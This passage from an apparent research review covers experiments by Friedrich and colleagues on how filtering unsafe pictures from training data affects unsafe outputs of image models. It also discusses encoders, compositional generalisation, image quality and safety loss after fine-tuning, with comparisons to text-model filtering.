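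Developers can therefore lower the rate of unsafe outputs by adding safe pictures as well as by removing unsafe ones. Adding seven million safe pictures to the corpus in the last row gives the corpus in the second row, and the rate falls by more than five points although every unsafe picture is still there. A filter that removes only some of the unsafe pictures brings a less than proportional benefit. On the smaller set of prompts, halving the share of unsafe pictures from 1.2% to 0.6% achieved only about 37% of the reduction that removing every flagged picture did.

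### Ordinary prompts

With ordinary prompts, every model produced about 1% unsafe pictures (0.5% to 1.5%), and one of the two models trained on the highest shares of unsafe pictures had the lowest rate. With prompts meant to provoke unsafe pictures, the rate was 18.3% for the model trained on no flagged pictures, 22.8% when 1.2% of the training pictures were flagged, and 29.2% when 9.6% were. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that filtering protects against people who try to get unsafe pictures but makes no difference for other users.

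That conclusion may be too strong, because a test of a thousand ordinary prompts with one picture each would not reliably detect a change of a few tenths of a percentage point. A change that small could matter in a service that generates millions of pictures a day. The nudity filter in Stable Diffusion 2.0 also seemed to help with prompts that asked for nothing sexual, although the new encoder may explain part of the improvement.

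Filtering has helped with harmless prompts in text models too. Assuming every prompt carried the same risk, DeepMind's strictest filter reduced the share of offensive continuations after inoffensive prompts from about 2.3% to 0.7%. The text and image results may differ because the half-sentences in the text test leave room for a rude ending, whereas an ordinary caption describes a whole harmless scene and leaves the model little to add.

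### What remains at zero

Even the model trained on no flagged pictures produced unsafe ones for about a sixth of all prompts. Friedrich and colleagues tested several possible causes by training more models, all on datasets with a nominally zero share of unsafe pictures.

| Pictures removed | Source of the pictures | Text encoder | Unsafe share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by LlavaGuard | AI-generated | T5-Gemma | 16.6% |
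| Flagged by any of four classifiers | AI-generated | T5-Gemma | 13.6% |
| Flagged by LlavaGuard | Real photographs | T5-Gemma | 23.1% |
| Flagged by LlavaGuard | AI-generated | CLIP | 14.7% |
| Flagged by LlavaGuard | AI-generated | SafeCLIP | 9.6% |

Because LlavaGuard could have missed unsafe pictures, the researchers also removed everything that any of four classifiers flagged. This removed another 14.7% of the corpus but lowered the rate by only three points. Only 1% of the pictures that LlavaGuard had passed were flagged by at least two of the other three classifiers. In the main experiment, a 1.2% share of unsafe pictures added four points, which suggests that such misses could explain the three-point drop but not the remaining rate of 13.6%.

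A model trained on 1.5 million filtered real photographs produced unsafe images at a higher rate than one trained on filtered AI-generated pictures, so unsafe outputs after filtering were not limited to models trained on AI-generated pictures. But the researchers did not train a model on unfiltered photographs, so the experiment doesn't show how much filtering helps with the kind of corpus most developers start from.

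The text encoder made the largest difference. SafeCLIP, a version of the CLIP encoder trained to unlearn unsafe concepts, reduced the rate from 14.7% to 9.6%. The "zero" in these experiments refers only to the training pictures. The standard encoders were trained on other data, which the researchers did not filter, and could pass on what they had learned about unsafe subjects.

These figures are imprecise. When the researchers trained five copies of the model without flagged pictures and generated five sets of pictures from each, the rate varied from 11.4% to 20.1%. The result for the four-classifier filter is well inside that range, so its benefit may be partly due to chance, but the results for SafeCLIP and for real photographs are outside it. The rate also depends on which classifier measures it. For the original zero-share model, it ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% across the four classifiers,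 though removing the flagged pictures lowered the rate on all four.

### Harmless parts, unsafe whole

Friedrich and colleagues attribute much of the floor in unsafe outputs to the model's ability to combine things it learned separately. Pictures of a kitchen knife and of two people talking are harmless, but a model that can draw both can also draw one person threatening the other with the knife. A filter that judges pictures one at a time can't prevent this without removing all the knives or all the people.

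The researchers reach this explanation mostly by elimination. In one test, they found the direction that separated the encoder's output for 400 unsafe prompts from its output for 400 safe ones, and removed it while the model was drawing. The rate did not fall (16.8% against 15.6%), which they take as a sign that the cause lies in the part of the model that draws. But the test rules out only one direction in the encoder, and SafeCLIP shows that the encoder has considerable influence. Nobody has tested the explanation directly, for example by removing one harmless ingredient from the corpus and checking whether the unsafe combination disappears.

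The results for different kinds of picture offer some support. Output of nudity and sexual content followed the share in the corpus most closely, while output of hate and self-harm hardly did. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model has to be trained on nudity to produce it, whereas depicting humiliation depends on how ordinary figures are arranged. The evidence on hate is thin, however, because only about 3,000 of the original 8 million pictures fell into that category, and removing so few could hardly have changed the output much.

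The idea applies easily to sentences, perhaps more easily than to pictures, because most insults are made of ordinary words. The small text models in the experiment with invented drugs also combined harmless text into harmful answers. Offensive language therefore resembles the hateful pictures more than the nudes, so the success of filtering against nudity is poor evidence that filtering will work against insults.

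The amount of unsafe output that remains after filtering an image model's training data does not generalize to language models. With provoking prompts, removing the unsafe pictures that made up 1.2% of the original training set reduced unsafe outputs by a fifth, while DeepMind's strictest text filter cut offensive continuations of offensive prompts by about three quarters. But DeepMind deleted far more of its corpus and used the same classifier to filter the data and grade the outputs. Its models also had no encoder pretrained on unfiltered data, so their only sources of information about abuse were the filtered corpus and the prompt.

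### Quality and later training

Filtering did not measurably reduce the quality of the pictures. Friedrich and colleagues measured an FID of 28.1 without the flagged pictures and 27.9 with them. FID measures how much a set of generated pictures differs from a set of real ones, so lower scores are better. Scores for how well a picture matches its caption and how much people would probably like it also stayed about the same. Text models lost some ability under Perspective's stricter thresholds, but those filters deleted far more than 1.2% of the corpus. FID would also not have detected losses limited to subjects such as surgery or classical sculpture, because the captions in that test describe everyday scenes.

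Some of the safety gained by filtering disappeared when the researchers trained every model further on about 3,100 attractive pictures that all four classifiers labeled safe. Such training is a common way to make a model's output look better.

| Unsafe share of the corpus | Unsafe outputs before | Unsafe outputs after |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
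| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

The order of the models stayed the same, and Friedrich and colleagues stress that the gap between the first and last rows narrowed only from 9.8 points to 6.9. The first two rows matter more to a developer deciding whether to filter, because unsafe pictures naturally made up 1.2% of this corpus. The gap between those two rows shrank from four points to 1.3, a small difference compared with the variation between training runs. Training on harmless mathematics lessons had similarly weakened SafeLM's refusals.

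The researchers suspect that the extra training made the models better at drawing realistic pictures of everything, including what the provoking prompts asked for. The models went through the small collection about 1,600 times, which is extreme, but a run one twentieth as long raised the zero-share model's rate of unsafe pictures by the same amount. In that shorter run, the rate for the model with SafeCLIP rose about as much, from 9.2% to 18.6%, but stayed below the 24.5% reached by the model with the standard encoder.
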